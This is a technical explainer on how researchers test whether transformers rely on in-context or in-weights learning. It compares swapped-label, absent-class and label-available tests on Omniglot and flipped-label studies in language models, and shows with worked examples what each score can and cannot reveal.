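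Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on the training regime, and later results support this. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that exponent 1 gave a compromise between ICL and IWL, but they describe both as suboptimal and the conditions as restrictive. When they widened the encoder's output from 64 to 512 dimensions, then compressed it back to 64 to keep the transformer the same, ICL almost disappeared and IWL improved substantially. They suggest that a transformer tends not to use the context when the vector for a single drawing already contains enough to solve the task.

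Coexistence may also be temporary. In longer training runs in 2023, Singh and colleagues found that a skew exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak of ICL and made its later decline more gradual, while with an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared. They conclude that a moderate skew postpones the loss of ICL, and that training must stop at the right time for a network to have both abilities.

### What an average over classes can hide

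Chan and colleagues detected the memorised classes at exponent 1 only because they tested the ten most common classes separately. A network that had memorised only those ten classes would score about 0.08 percent on an absent-class test that draws its queries evenly from all 12,800 classes, and would appear to have no IWL. If the test drew queries with the training frequencies instead, the same network would score 29 percent at exponent 1 and 94 percent at exponent 2. The last column of the table above gives its accuracy in each case.

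In their Zipfian runs, Singh and colleagues drew the queries for the absent-class test with the training frequencies. They point out that high IWL accuracy at exponent 2 is unsurprising, because a handful of classes then dominate the test. Their score measures how often memory would suffice on data like the training data, whereas drawing classes evenly would show how many the network has memorised.

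Splitting the classes in two doesn't fully solve the problem, because the "rare" group begins at rank 11. At exponent 1, the rank-11 class still makes up almost one percent of the data, more than a thousand times as much as the lowest-ranked class. A network that had memorised every class from rank 11 to rank 100 would score only about 0.7 percent on an even draw from the 12,790 rare classes, which would be hard to tell from zero on a bar chart. The result for rare classes shows that the network hadn't memorised most of them, but finding where memorisation stops would require a test with narrower frequency bands.

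The results at exponent 1 suggest that the network recalls the labels of common characters and reads the labels of rare ones from the context, which is roughly how Singh and colleagues summarise the finding. The evidence is indirect, however. Chan and colleagues tested ICL on held-out characters in these runs, and their comparison of trained with held-out characters covers the other four experiments but not this one. It's reasonable to think that a network that can match new characters can also match rare ones. For common characters, the tests show that the network can recall the label when the context doesn't help, but not which source it uses when the context does help.

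Running the neutral-label test separately on common and rare characters would fill most of this gap, and the code that Google DeepMind released has sequence types for both. Two-label scoring would show whether the network can still use new labels from the context for characters it has memorised, and all-label scoring would show whether it outputs the memorised label instead. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* has a similar gap, because its ICL probe contains only rare tokens and its IWL probe only common ones. A network could score high on both probes by using ICL only on rare tokens and IWL only on common ones, or by using both strategies on all tokens.

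Chen and colleagues took drawings from the ten most common classes and compared the vectors that the network computed for the query when the context paired the character with 0, paired it with 1, or didn't contain it. In a network trained at exponent 2, the vectors formed clear groups by character, and the label in the context made no visible difference. At exponent 0, the label shifted the vectors, but the characters didn't form distinct groups. At exponent 1, the vectors showed some grouping by character and some shift with the label. So the context seems to affect the vectors even for the characters that a network is most likely to have memorised. This is some evidence against a strict division by frequency, though a change in the vectors doesn't necessarily change the answer.

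### An ability that the network doesn't use by default

Chan and colleagues also rescored their ICL tests with all labels allowed. The overall pattern was the same, and exponent 1 was still the only setting in which both ICL and IWL on common classes were significantly above chance. The networks trained at exponent 1 did very well with two-label scoring but relatively worse with all-label scoring, because they were less likely to output a label from the context.

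Many sequences had $z_o > z_r > z_w$ in the formula above. The networks had matched the query to the right drawings and scored the right label above the wrong one, but they scored a label from outside the context higher still. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that a network can process a sequence in both ways, with uncertainty about which result to output.

This is plausible, but the rival label can't be a memory of the query itself, because the test used held-out characters, which have no stored labels. The network may have recalled the label of a trained character that looks similar, or it may have become less likely to copy from the context in general, since recalling stored labels worked so well for common characters. Chan and colleagues counted how often the networks output a context label, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A simple preference for frequent labels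 is unlikely to be the cause. The context labels, 0 and 1, were also the two most common labels in the Zipfian runs, together making up about 15 percent of the data at exponent 1, so such a preference should have made the networks output them more often.

Whatever the cause, the two-label score shows that ICL is present in these networks, and the all-label score shows that it often doesn't determine the output. A network whose all-label accuracy falls may therefore still be capable of ICL but have stopped using it. A fall in two-label accuracy to 50 percent is stronger evidence that the network has lost ICL, because the context no longer helps it choose even between the two labels in that context.

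Scoring all labels on trained characters would test memory directly against the context, because the memorised label, 23, could then score higher than the context label, 0. But this would test only for pure IWL, because a network that relies on CIWL chooses among the labels in the context, and 23 isn't one of them on this test. To test for CIWL as well, researchers have to put the memorised label back into the context, beside the wrong character.

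## Swapped labels that contradict memory

The swapped-label test exchanges the labels of two characters from training. In the example from Singh and colleagues (2023), the context contains four drawings of X labelled 24 and four of Y labelled 23, and the query is another drawing of X. A network that relies on the context outputs 24, which counts as correct, while one that relies on memory outputs 23, the label X had in training.

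### From flipped reviews to swapped characters

The test comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), in which Jerry Wei and colleagues gave language models a series of labelled texts, such as reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by one more text to label. They then flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt, until every good review was marked "negative" and every bad one "positive". A model that relies on the prompt will then call a good review negative, while one that relies on pretraining (its original training on large amounts of text) will still call it positive.

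Papers score this test in opposite ways. Wei and colleagues counted the original labels as correct, so a model that perfectly follows a prompt with every label flipped scores 0 percent. Singh and colleagues (2023), who credit them with the idea, count the label from the context as correct, so the same behaviour scores 100 percent. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) also counts the flipped label as correct.

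Singh and colleagues (2023) used the swapped-label test in an appendix, as a stricter alternative to the neutral-label test. They ran it on networks with a frozen image encoder, because ICL rises and falls sooner with fixed image vectors, and they stopped these runs earlier than their main ones. The networks trained on either 1,600 or 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings per class. With 1,600 classes, accuracy rose and then fell, but never passed 0.5. With 12,800 classes, it went above 0.5 and then declined, before any decline was visible on the neutral-label test. They see a possible parallel between the effect of more varied training data here and the finding that larger language models were better at following flipped labels.

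Singh and colleagues (2025), who call the test "Flip", found the same dependence on the number of classes. They used two pairs in the context and two-label scoring. With 12,800 classes, accuracy peaked early, then fell through 0.5 to 0. With 1,600 classes, ICL rose and fell less when each class had 20 drawings, and never appeared when each had five. They suggest that with fewer classes the stored associations form too quickly for ICL to develop. This is plausible because, when all classes are equally common, the model trains on each class's label eight times as often with 1,600 classes as with 12,800.

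The result for the 2023 networks with 1,600 classes is less clear. Singh and colleagues (2023) suggest that these networks may have overridden their stored labels on some sequences, but they don't state in their appendix whether the test used two-label or all-label scoring. With two-label scoring, an untrained network's accuracy starts at about 0.5, so it must have dropped before it rose. With all-label scoring, accuracy starts near zero, and a rise towards 0.5 could simply mean that the network had learned to output one of the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues report in the same appendix that copying helped these networks on another test. The result for 12,800 classes doesn't have this ambiguity, because neither memory nor random copying can push accuracy above 0.5.

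### Why a low score doesn't mean that ICL is gone

Suppose that matching the query to the context raises the score of the label beside X by $c$, while memory raises the score of X's usual label by $w$. On a swapped sequence, these two work against each other:

$$z_{24} - z_{23} = c - w,$$

where $z_{24}$ and $z_{23}$ are the network's scores for the two labels. On the neutral-label test, memory favours neither 0 nor 1, so the difference between the right label and the wrong one is just $c$. On a training sequence, both favour 23, and the difference is $c + w$. (Real networks needn't add up the two influences this neatly, but the simplification is enough to show what the test compares.)

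A network with $c = 2$ and $w = 3$ gives the right label a probability of 0.88 against the wrong one on the neutral-label test, and passes every time. On the swapped-label test, $c - w = -1$, so the network gives 24 a probability of only 0.27 and fails every time, even though it uses the context equally well in both tests.

A low score on swapped labels therefore shows that memory is dominant, but the context may still have a large effect. Likewise, a high score does not rule out substantial memorisation, because a network with $c = 2$ and $w = 1$ would get every swapped sequence right. If $w$ keeps growing, accuracy can fall from 1 to 0 while $c$ stays the same. The long overlap of the two strategies that Singh and colleagues (2025) found fits this pattern.

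Dominance also depends on how hard it is to match drawings in the training data. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences in which the context contained the exact drawing used as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. Each character still had 20 drawings, so the associations to memorise were the same as before, but matching was easier. In the two-layer network, accuracy on swapped labels rose to 1 and stayed there. In a 12-layer network with the 2023 set-up, accuracy showed no sign of falling.

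The swapped-label test can compare context with memory only if the network has memorised some labels. Early in training, before it has memorised any, $w$ is zero, and 23 and 24 are as neutral for X and Y as 0 and 1, so the test is equivalent to a neutral-label test. A high score then shows that the network can use the context, but not that the context would override an established memory. Singh and colleagues take ICL to dominate the output at the early peak in the 2025 runs. ICL does determine the answers there, but memory had only begun to form. To judge how strong that memory was, researchers need a separate measure of it at the same checkpoint, split by class frequency if some characters are much more common than others.

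### Three ways to score 0.5

Singh and colleagues (2025) interpret an accuracy of 0.5 as the point where ICL and CIWL are equally strong. That may be right for their networks, but accuracy depends only on which label the network ranks first on each sequence, and quite different networks can get half the sequences right. The three networks below are hypothetical, and their probabilities compare only the two labels in the context.

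| Network | Accuracy | Probability of the context's answer on single sequences | Answer when the pairs are reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the context for half the characters and memory for the rest | 50% | 0.98 or 0.02 | Stays the same |
| Comes close to a tie on every sequence | 50% | 0.45 to 0.55 | May change |
| Repeats the last label in the context | 50% | 0.98 or 0.02 | Changes whenever the last label changes |

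Probabilities on single sequences are enough to identify the network that rates the labels almost equally, but not to separate the other two, which are both confident and wrong half the time. Researchers could try to tell those two apart by showing the same drawings and labels in a different order. Reordering would detect a network that repeats the last label, but a network might instead copy blindly through a fixed bias toward certain labels, which reordering wouldn't reveal.

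A network with high training accuracy can't always be copying blindly, because the distractor class would make it fail on many training sequences. But it might copy blindly only when context and memory disagree, since nothing in training taught it how to settle such conflicts. Every sequence in the swapped-label test contains such a conflict, so high training accuracy doesn't show how the network will handle the test.

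*Contrast Matters* measures copying directly, in a task with graded similarity between inputs. A model that copies blindly gives an output close to some label in the context, whether or not the example beside that label resembles the query. For two of the three training methods in the paper, blind copying declined during training, and in-weights or in-context learning replaced it. A similar measurement on the Omniglot task could show whether a score near 0.5 at a particular checkpoint comes from copying.

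### What margins would add

The difference between the two scores, or *margin*, contains more information than the answer. Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the score of the label beside X minus the score of the other label when the context has the usual labels, and let $m_{\text{swap}}$ be the same difference after the labels have traded places. If the two influences simply add up, then

$$c = \frac{m_{\text{train}} + m_{\text{swap}}}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{m_{\text{train}} - m_{\text{swap}}}{2}.$$

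In the example above, the margins are 5 and $-1$, which recover $c = 2$ and $w = 3$. If researchers saved the margins at every checkpoint, they could see whether accuracy fell because the use of context weakened, memory strengthened, or both. The estimate would be rough, because the swapped sequence is unfamiliar, which might itself change how well the network matches drawings.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, score language models by margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means that the right label is about seven times as probable. When they disabled a group of attention heads that work against the most recent label, the margin nearly tripled. Such an increase doesn't change accuracy on prompts that the model already labels correctly. When the labels are meaningful words, they trace one part of the margin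 to the examples in the prompt and another part to the meaning of the words, much like the division between $c$ and $w$.

### What a score of 0 leaves open

An accuracy of 0 is consistent with two kinds of memory, pure IWL and CIWL. A network using pure IWL outputs 23 because its weights associate X with 23. A network using CIWL also outputs 23, because it selects X's stored label from the labels in the context, where 23 is paired with Y. The test can't distinguish the two because the memorised label is present in every sequence. Singh and colleagues (2023) interpreted a score of 0 as IWL, while Singh and colleagues (2025) interpreted it as CIWL. The 2025 interpretation is based on a different test, in which the networks almost never produced the right label when it was missing from the context.

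With all-label scoring, a network could also score 0 by answering 7 or 900, which would be evidence for neither source.

### Putting the conflict into training

Swapped sequences never occur in the usual training data, so an odd score may partly reflect their unfamiliarity. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) avoids this problem in a task for state-space models, which carry a running summary of the sequence forward instead of attending back to earlier items. The inputs are fixed random vectors, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. The query's vector always appears in the context, but each label in the context is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The right answer is the label shown in the context, flipped or not.

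A network that relies only on memory can therefore reach an accuracy of $1 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, it would get 90 percent of all sequences right, but none of those with a flipped label for the query. Researchers know exactly which label the weights could have stored, and the network has already seen contradictions during training. The drawback is that training now rewards using the context. A good score on the flipped cases shows that the network learned what its training required, whereas the Omniglot test measures which source the network relies on when either would have worked in training.

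### Flipped labels in language models

In the language-model experiments of 2023, whether a model followed swapped labels seemed to depend on its size. Wei and colleagues put 16 examples per class in the prompt and measured accuracy on the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with no labels flipped to 22.5 percent with all of them flipped. A model that always followed the flipped labels, with the same error rate as before, would have fallen to 9.7 percent. The accuracy of smaller models changed little. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, which can be read in the same three ways as an accuracy of 0.5 on swapped characters.

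Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", which resembles the neutral-label test. Their comparison of ordinary PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, shows why both tests are needed. The instruction-tuned models did better with "foo" and "bar" but were worse at following flipped labels. When labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31 percent, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Instruction tuning had improved the models' use of context but had increased their reliance on memory even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* then trained instruction-tuned models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. This restored their ability to follow flipped labels, although the additional training included no flipped labels.

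Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy, with anywhere from zero examples to as many as the input could hold. Their models followed flipped labels significantly more often than chance, but with less confidence than they had for the usual labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. They concluded that examples in the prompt can't fully overcome what a model learned in pretraining. They also disputed both earlier claims, that large models override their prior knowledge and that small models don't change their predictions. The disagreement about large models depends partly on the measure. If a model gives the flipped label a probability of 0.6 on every text, its accuracy on flipped labels is perfect, which suggests that it has overridden its memory,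 but the probabilities show that memory still strongly affects its predictions.

Accuracy near one half remains hard to interpret. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small language models matched the inverted labels on 51.6 percent of texts in one film-review dataset and 52.6 percent in another. The paper interprets this as a failure to learn the new mapping. It also reports that no answer matched both the true and inverted labels, but this would hold for any model because the two labels always differ. The percentages don't show whether the models gave both labels similar probabilities on every review or strongly favored the true label on some reviews and the inverted label on others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring the probability of the flipped label. It finds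 that a model needs many more examples to flip sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

The more recent *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared transformers with the state-space models Mamba and Mamba2 and with Hymba and Zamba2, which combine both designs. All had roughly one billion parameters. In tasks such as hate-speech detection, the study consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one from the same task, both in the examples and in the answers counted as right. Every model did better with these examples than with none, and models with attention gained the most. Mamba2 and Zamba2 improved even though correctly labelled examples had hardly helped them.

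These gains show that the examples had an effect, but not that context outweighed memory. A model that labels 80 percent of texts correctly without examples can get at most 20 percent right once the labels are flipped. If flipped examples only made it guess at random between two labels, it would gain 30 points without having learned the new mapping. This could also explain why Mamba2 and Zamba2 gained more from flipped examples than from correct ones. Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found differences between models with similar scores.

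The result is harder to interpret in language models for two reasons. First, $w$ is unknown and differs from text to text. Researchers know that X carried the label 23 in every Omniglot training sequence, but they don't know how often a given review appeared in a language model's pretraining data, or how strongly the model associates similar reviews with "positive". Second, a model that calls a good review positive after flipped examples may have followed a strong association, or it may have failed to work out the mapping from the examples.

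The labels also have meanings of their own. The number 23 is connected with X only through training, but "positive" describes a good review, so a model can use the word's meaning without having stored a label for that review or any like it. Meaning can also help a model follow the flipped prompt. It could use what it learned in pretraining to classify a review as good, infer from the examples that the labels are swapped, and answer "negative". That answer would follow the context but also depend on stored knowledge.

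Arbitrary labels remove most of this difficulty. When Kossen and colleagues used A and B as labels, their models learned either assignment about equally well, which suggests that pretraining had given them no preference. To avoid familiar texts too, they built a task from private messages between two of the authors, asking models to identify who wrote each message. Nearly all of the models did better than guessing, so they could learn a mapping that pretraining hadn't supplied. But such a task tests only whether a model can learn from context. It can't show whether context would override memory, because the model has no stored answer for the context to contradict.

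## Queries whose class is missing from the context

The *absent-class test* checks whether a network can produce a memorised label without seeing it in the context, which a score of 0 on swapped labels can't show. Researchers leave both the query's class and its label out of the context. Chan and colleagues use nine different trained characters per sequence. Eight appear in the context with their usual labels, and the ninth is the query. In an example from Singh and colleagues (2023), the context pairs A with 0, C with 2, F with 5 and so on, and the query is X, which had the label 23 in training. Neither X nor 23 appears in the context, so the network has to recall the label.

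With all-label scoring, a network that guesses uniformly is right on average once in 1,600 or 12,800 sequences, depending on the number of classes. A network that only outputs labels from the context is never right. This difference is too small to see in practice. With 12,800 labels and 10,000 test sequences, the guessing network would average 0.78 correct answers and would get none almost half the time.

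### Memory that the test can miss

In fully bursty training, the context always contains the correct label, so training never penalises a network for answering only with labels from the context. Such a network might have memorised the labels of all 1,600 characters and use them to choose among the context labels, but it would still score zero on the absent-class test.

Including some non-bursty sequences in training changes this because, as in the test, the query's class is usually missing from their context. With 1,600 classes and eight randomly drawn pairs, the query's class appears in the context by chance only about 0.5 percent of the time. So when 90 percent of the training sequences are bursty, roughly one in ten sequences trains the network to recall a label that isn't in the context.

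In the 2022 results, accuracy on queries whose class was absent from the context fell as the share of bursty training sequences rose. Raising that share also gave the model less practice with such queries, so some of the drop could come from the test becoming less familiar. The comparison of different numbers of classes is safer in this respect because the share of bursty sequences stayed the same.

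*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also includes queries whose class is missing from the context in training. Each context holds a single example, which belongs to the query's class in 90 percent of the sequences and to some other class in the rest. A network could get the 90 percent right by copying the one label in the context without comparing any inputs, and only the remaining sequences would penalise it for doing so. The paper reports a phase of training in which a two-layer transformer could do both in-context and in-weights learning.

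Singh and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on absent-class sequences alone, where only recall works, and found that they could learn the labels. Wider networks did better, so capacity plays some role. The low scores after fully bursty training therefore don't mean that these networks are incapable of pure IWL. The experiment can't show how much a network has memorised when its training never required it to recall a label without seeing it in the context.

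The same uncertainty affects *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which compares four networks: one with 12 layers, one with 4, one grown from 4 layers to 12, and a looped one that applies the same four layers three times. All the training sequences were bursty. The looped network did about as well as the grown one on held-out characters but much worse on the absent-class test, and the paper suggests that looping can weaken in-weights learning. The number of independent layers can't explain the gap by itself, since the 4-layer network has as many as the looped one but scored about the same as the grown one. The looped network may have memorised fewer labels, or it may have memorised just as many but depend more on seeing the right one in the context. Neither of the paper's two probes of these networks, one for ICL and one for IWL, can distinguish these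 possibilities.

A falling score is also hard to interpret. When Singh and colleagues (2023) added a penalty on large weights, accuracy on the absent-class test started low, rose, and then declined. They describe this as transience of in-weights learning. The networks may have lost their stored associations, or they may have kept them and become less likely to output a label that wasn't in the context.

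### Putting the right label back

Singh and colleagues introduced a second version of the test, the *label-available test*, in an appendix to the 2023 paper. They knew that transformers tend to copy from their input, and noted that training could encourage this because the right label is always in the context. So they took absent-class sequences and replaced one of the context's labels, chosen at random, with the right label for the query. In their example, the query is X, whose label is 23, and character B's label is changed from 1 to 23. Nothing in the context connects X with 23.

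As a side effect, the change gives B a label that belongs to X, whereas in the absent-class test every pair in the context appeared in training. This is unavoidable with fixed labels, because 23 belongs only to X. If the false pair has any effect, it probably makes the test harder, so it's unlikely to explain a high score.

In the new version, a network can also succeed by copying a label at random. With eight different labels in the context, it would be right 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent if it guessed among all 1,600 labels. In the 2023 runs, accuracy began to rise earlier on the label-available test than on the absent-class test, and the networks performed better on it. Singh and colleagues attributed the difference to copying. Random copying could explain a small improvement, but a score well above 12.5 percent would mean that the network was using its memory to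 choose which label to copy. In their discussion of limitations, Singh and colleagues suggest that a network might combine copying and memory, with the context narrowing down the possible answers.

Other tasks can accidentally mix sequences that contain the correct answer with sequences that don't. The IWL probe in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* uses a vocabulary of 16 common tokens. The paper shuffles the context to remove the pair needed for the answer, but the answer itself may still appear. If the eight context tokens were independent draws from the 16, the correct one would be among them in about 40 percent of the sequences. This would hardly ever happen by chance in Omniglot, which has hundreds or thousands of labels.

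### The gap between the two scores

The difference was much clearer in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues (2025), which trained on 12,800 classes with two pairs in the context. Late in training, its accuracy was about 98.7 percent on the label-available test. On the absent-class test, where chance is 0.008 percent, its accuracy was only 0.08 percent even after a much longer run.

These two figures aren't directly comparable. The 98.7 percent counts only the two labels in the context, so chance is 50 percent, while the 0.08 percent counts all 12,800. The difference in scoring could produce a gap like this even in a network that ignores the context completely. Suppose that such a network ranks the right label above a random wrong one 98.7 percent of the time. There are 12,799 wrong labels, so on average about

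$$0.013 \times 12{,}799 \approx 166$$

of them will rank above the right one, which might therefore almost never come first.

For this reason, Singh and colleagues also plotted both tests with all 12,800 labels counted, over a run 16 times as long as the main one. Accuracy still levelled off at a high value on the label-available test and stayed close to zero on the absent-class test. On that scale, random copying would give at most 50 percent accuracy on the label-available test, and a network that ignored the context would score about the same on both. The network must therefore have stored something about X and 23, but it could use this knowledge only when 23 was in the context.

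### Context-constrained in-weights learning

Singh and colleagues define a network as using the hybrid strategy CIWL if it scores above chance on the label-available test but at chance on the absent-class test.

A formula shows how little separates it from pure IWL. Let $m(x, \ell)$ be the strength of the stored association between a drawing $x$ and a label $\ell$. For a query $x_q$, the two strategies answer

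$$\text{IWL: } \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} m(x_q, \ell), \qquad \text{CIWL: } \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{C}} m(x_q, \ell),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ contains every label in the task and $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the labels in the current context. Both choose the label with the strongest association. Neither uses the pairing of drawings and labels in the context, which is what ICL relies on.

It makes sense that bursty training would lead to CIWL. Picking one label out of 12,800 takes about 13.6 bits of information about the drawing, compared with one bit for choosing between two labels. A network that chooses only among the labels in the context can therefore rely on much cruder associations. Fully bursty training never penalises this, because it has no sequences without the query's class.

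The definition describes behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the network. Suppose that memory adds 3 to the score of X's own label, 23, whatever the context, and that copying adds 5 to the score of every label in the context. On the absent-class test, 23 scores 3 and the labels in the context score 5 each, so the network is always wrong. On the label-available test, 23 scores 8 and the other label scores 5, so the network is always right. The two tests would classify this as CIWL, even though memory adds the same amount to 23 in both, and the network fails the absent-class test only because copying adds more to the other labels.

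Rescoring the absent-class test could reveal a network that has stored the query's label in its weights but ranks the labels in the context above it. If researchers excluded the context's labels and ranked only the others, the correct label would come first, and accuracy would rise to nearly 100 percent. A network that needs to see the label in the context would stay near chance. Singh and colleagues intervened on their own network's attention heads and found that the heads attend to the label in the context that matches the one stored in the weights, and copy it.

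Some networks that memorise don't end up with pure CIWL. When Singh and colleagues reduced the number of classes and of drawings per class, they saw some growth in pure IWL late in training. The growth was much larger in networks that also had *MLP layers*, which process each position in the sequence separately and which earlier work links to stored facts. Such a network might score 30 percent on the absent-class test and 95 percent on the label-available one. It wouldn't meet the strict definition of CIWL, although on many sequences it would clearly depend on having the label in the context.

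Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL might have a counterpart in language models, though they didn't test this. Some researchers argue that the examples in a prompt often don't teach a model anything new and mainly help it recognise a task it already knows. A model could do this by looking up which labels appear in the prompt and then choosing among them from memory.

### Four strategies on five tests

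The following table gives the accuracy a network would achieve if it used each strategy perfectly and on its own. It assumes the context contains two different labels. When ICL or CIWL provides no basis for choosing a label, the network picks one of these two at random, as Singh and colleagues also assume.

| Test | Labels counted | ICL | Pure IWL | CIWL | Random copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
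| Novel-class | Two in context | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Neutral-label | Two in context | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped-label | Two in context | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Absent-class | All | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-available | Two in context | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The novel-class and neutral-label tests separate ICL from the other three strategies, which all look like guessing. Swapped labels separate every pair except IWL and CIWL. On the label-available test, IWL and CIWL tie again, this time with perfect scores, while ICL and random copying stay at 50 percent. With the scoring in the table, IWL and CIWL differ only on the absent-class test.

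The absent-class test can't identify CIWL by itself, because ICL and random copying also score 0 on it, and an untrained network would be hard to tell apart from them. The label-available test rules these out by showing that the network has stored associations. If a network passes the label-available test and fails the absent-class test, with both scored over all labels, CIWL is the only one of the four strategies that fits.

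A score of 0 on swapped labels, which only IWL and CIWL produce, can replace the label-available test only for networks that use a single strategy. In the earlier example, the context adds 2 to the score of one label and memory adds 1 to the other. That network gets every swapped sequence right, so its score on swapped labels doesn't reveal its memory. On the label-available test, the context contains no drawing of X for ICL to match, so memory decides the answer even though it is the weaker influence. This test therefore let Singh and colleagues see CIWL developing while ICL still dominated the network's answers on swapped labels.

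The label-available test is also the better comparison because it adds only the query's label to an absent-class sequence. Swapped-label sequences contain both the query's class and its label, so if a network performed very differently on these and absent-class sequences, either addition could be the reason.

Counting all labels in every row would change only pure IWL's scores on the first two tests, lowering them to about 0. The neutral-label test would then also separate IWL from CIWL, but it still wouldn't distinguish CIWL from random copying.

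### Random and empty contexts in language models

In a language model, researchers can't easily remove an answer from the set of possible ones, because the output may be a whole sentence. *Contrast Matters* compares two outputs instead. The paper fine-tunes four open language models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on prompts that contain worked examples of tasks such as translation. It then gives each model the same sentence twice, once after randomly chosen examples and once with no examples, and measures how similar the two outputs are:

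$$\text{IWL-score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sim}(\hat{y}_C, \hat{y}_\varnothing)\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_C$ is the output after the random examples $C$, $\hat{y}_\varnothing$ is the output with an empty context, and the average runs over test sentences and random contexts. For translation, the similarity comes from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A high score means that unrelated examples hardly affect the output, as one would expect if the model relies on its weights.

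The score measures agreement between the model's two translations, so a model that produces the same bad translation both times will score high. A low score may mean that the model hasn't learned the task well enough to do without examples, or that the random examples distracted it from what it knows. The paper allows for both.

An empty context removes the query's class and label, as the absent-class test does, but it also removes every wrong label that a network might copy. This would reveal the memorised label in the hypothetical network described earlier, whose memory added 3 to the right label while copying added 5 to every label in the context. With no context labels to compete with the memorised one, that network answers 23. A network with true CIWL would have no labels to choose from and would have to guess.

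For the Omniglot networks, though, an empty context would differ from training even more than an absent class would. In the 2025 training data, the query is always the fifth item in the sequence, after two drawings and two labels, and the network learns a separate vector for each position. Without the context, the query would move to the first position, where the network was never trained to predict a label. Attention weights also have to add up to one, so all the weight would go to the query, whereas in a normal sequence the network can spread it over the context and the query. A correct answer without context would be good evidence of pure IWL, but a wrong one could just reflect the changes in position and attention.

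The language models in *Contrast Matters* don't have this problem to the same degree, because their fine-tuning prompts contained a random number of examples, from zero to five, and so included empty contexts. The paper compares models trained with randomly chosen examples, with the examples most similar to each sentence, and with a mixture. The IWL-score rose steadily for the random and mixed groups and was distinctly lower for the models trained on similar examples. Part of that low score could come from unfamiliarity with random contexts, since those models were trained mostly on prompts with related examples, much as a network trained on bursty sequences has only seen contexts that contain the query's class. But in most of the translation settings they were also less accurate when the examples had little to do with the sentence, so the weakness matters in practice, whatever its cause.

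*Contrast Matters* has a separate score for blind copying. The prompt includes a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, but the translations are shuffled so that none follows its own source. A model that relies on the prompt's pairings would give the wrong translation that now follows the paraphrase. The copying score measures how closely the output resembles any of the *other* translations in the prompt. The paper calls this a stress test because such prompts don't occur in training or in use.

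The correct translation is still in the prompt, paired with an unrelated sentence, just as the label 23 is paired with B in the label-available test. It therefore counts as one of the "other" translations, and a model that translates correctly from memory will produce something close to it. The paper uses BLEU here, which counts shared word sequences, so a translation in the model's own words would score lower than a verbatim copy, but good translation could still produce a moderate copying score. The decline that the paper reports for two of its three training methods is more convincing, since better translation alone would have raised the score.

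The ICL score has a related weakness. The prompt keeps the paraphrase's correct translation, and the score is higher when the output resembles the translations of similar sentences. A model that can already translate the sentence will score well for the same reason that a network with pure IWL does well on a bursty training sequence.

Two ordinary prompts with random examples provide direct evidence of blind copying. Asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, a model trained on similar examples returned the first example's translation word for word, though that example was about the amount of lactose in a tablet. In the other prompt, the model was given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group to translate into Tamil and copied the translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. According to the paper, the two sentences shared only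 the word "Iraq".

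## Synthetic tasks in which both solutions can be written down

Several groups have replaced Omniglot's characters with random vectors or abstract symbols so that they can write the in-context and in-weights solutions as formulas. They can then check whether a network's test scores or weights agree with either solution. This isn't possible in a translation task, because nobody can list what the model has memorised or write a formula for the right use of the examples. Omniglot gives researchers more control than translation, but its drawings still have to pass through an image encoder.

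### Classes as clusters of random vectors

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, gave each class a random centre $\mu_k$ with 63 coordinates. An item of that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$, usually 0.1, controls how much the items of a class differ. Two random centres in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a network can tell the classes apart without an image encoder. The context has eight item-label pairs, at least one of them from the query's class. Hundreds of classes share 32 labels. The network has two attention layers and a small classifier on top.

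Reddy measured memory with a version of the absent-class test that still allowed the query's class to occur in the context by chance. He measured ICL with a novel-class test that used newly drawn centres, and also with a swapped-label test.

Because the classes share labels, his memory test differs from the one on Omniglot. With eight pairs and only 32 labels, the query's label appears beside an unrelated item in more than a fifth of the memory sequences. A network with pure CIWL, the hybrid that uses memory to choose among the context's labels, could therefore score over 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for guessing. A reader might mistake that score for weak IWL.

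In Reddy's small network, the statistics of the training data affected ICL and IWL in much the same way as on Omniglot. His ICL measure counts all 32 labels, which revealed an intermediate stage. Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly from the chance level of 1/32 toward 1/8, as the network learned to output one of the eight context labels at random. It then jumped to nearly perfect. Scoring that compares only the labels in the context would show no progress during the slow stage.

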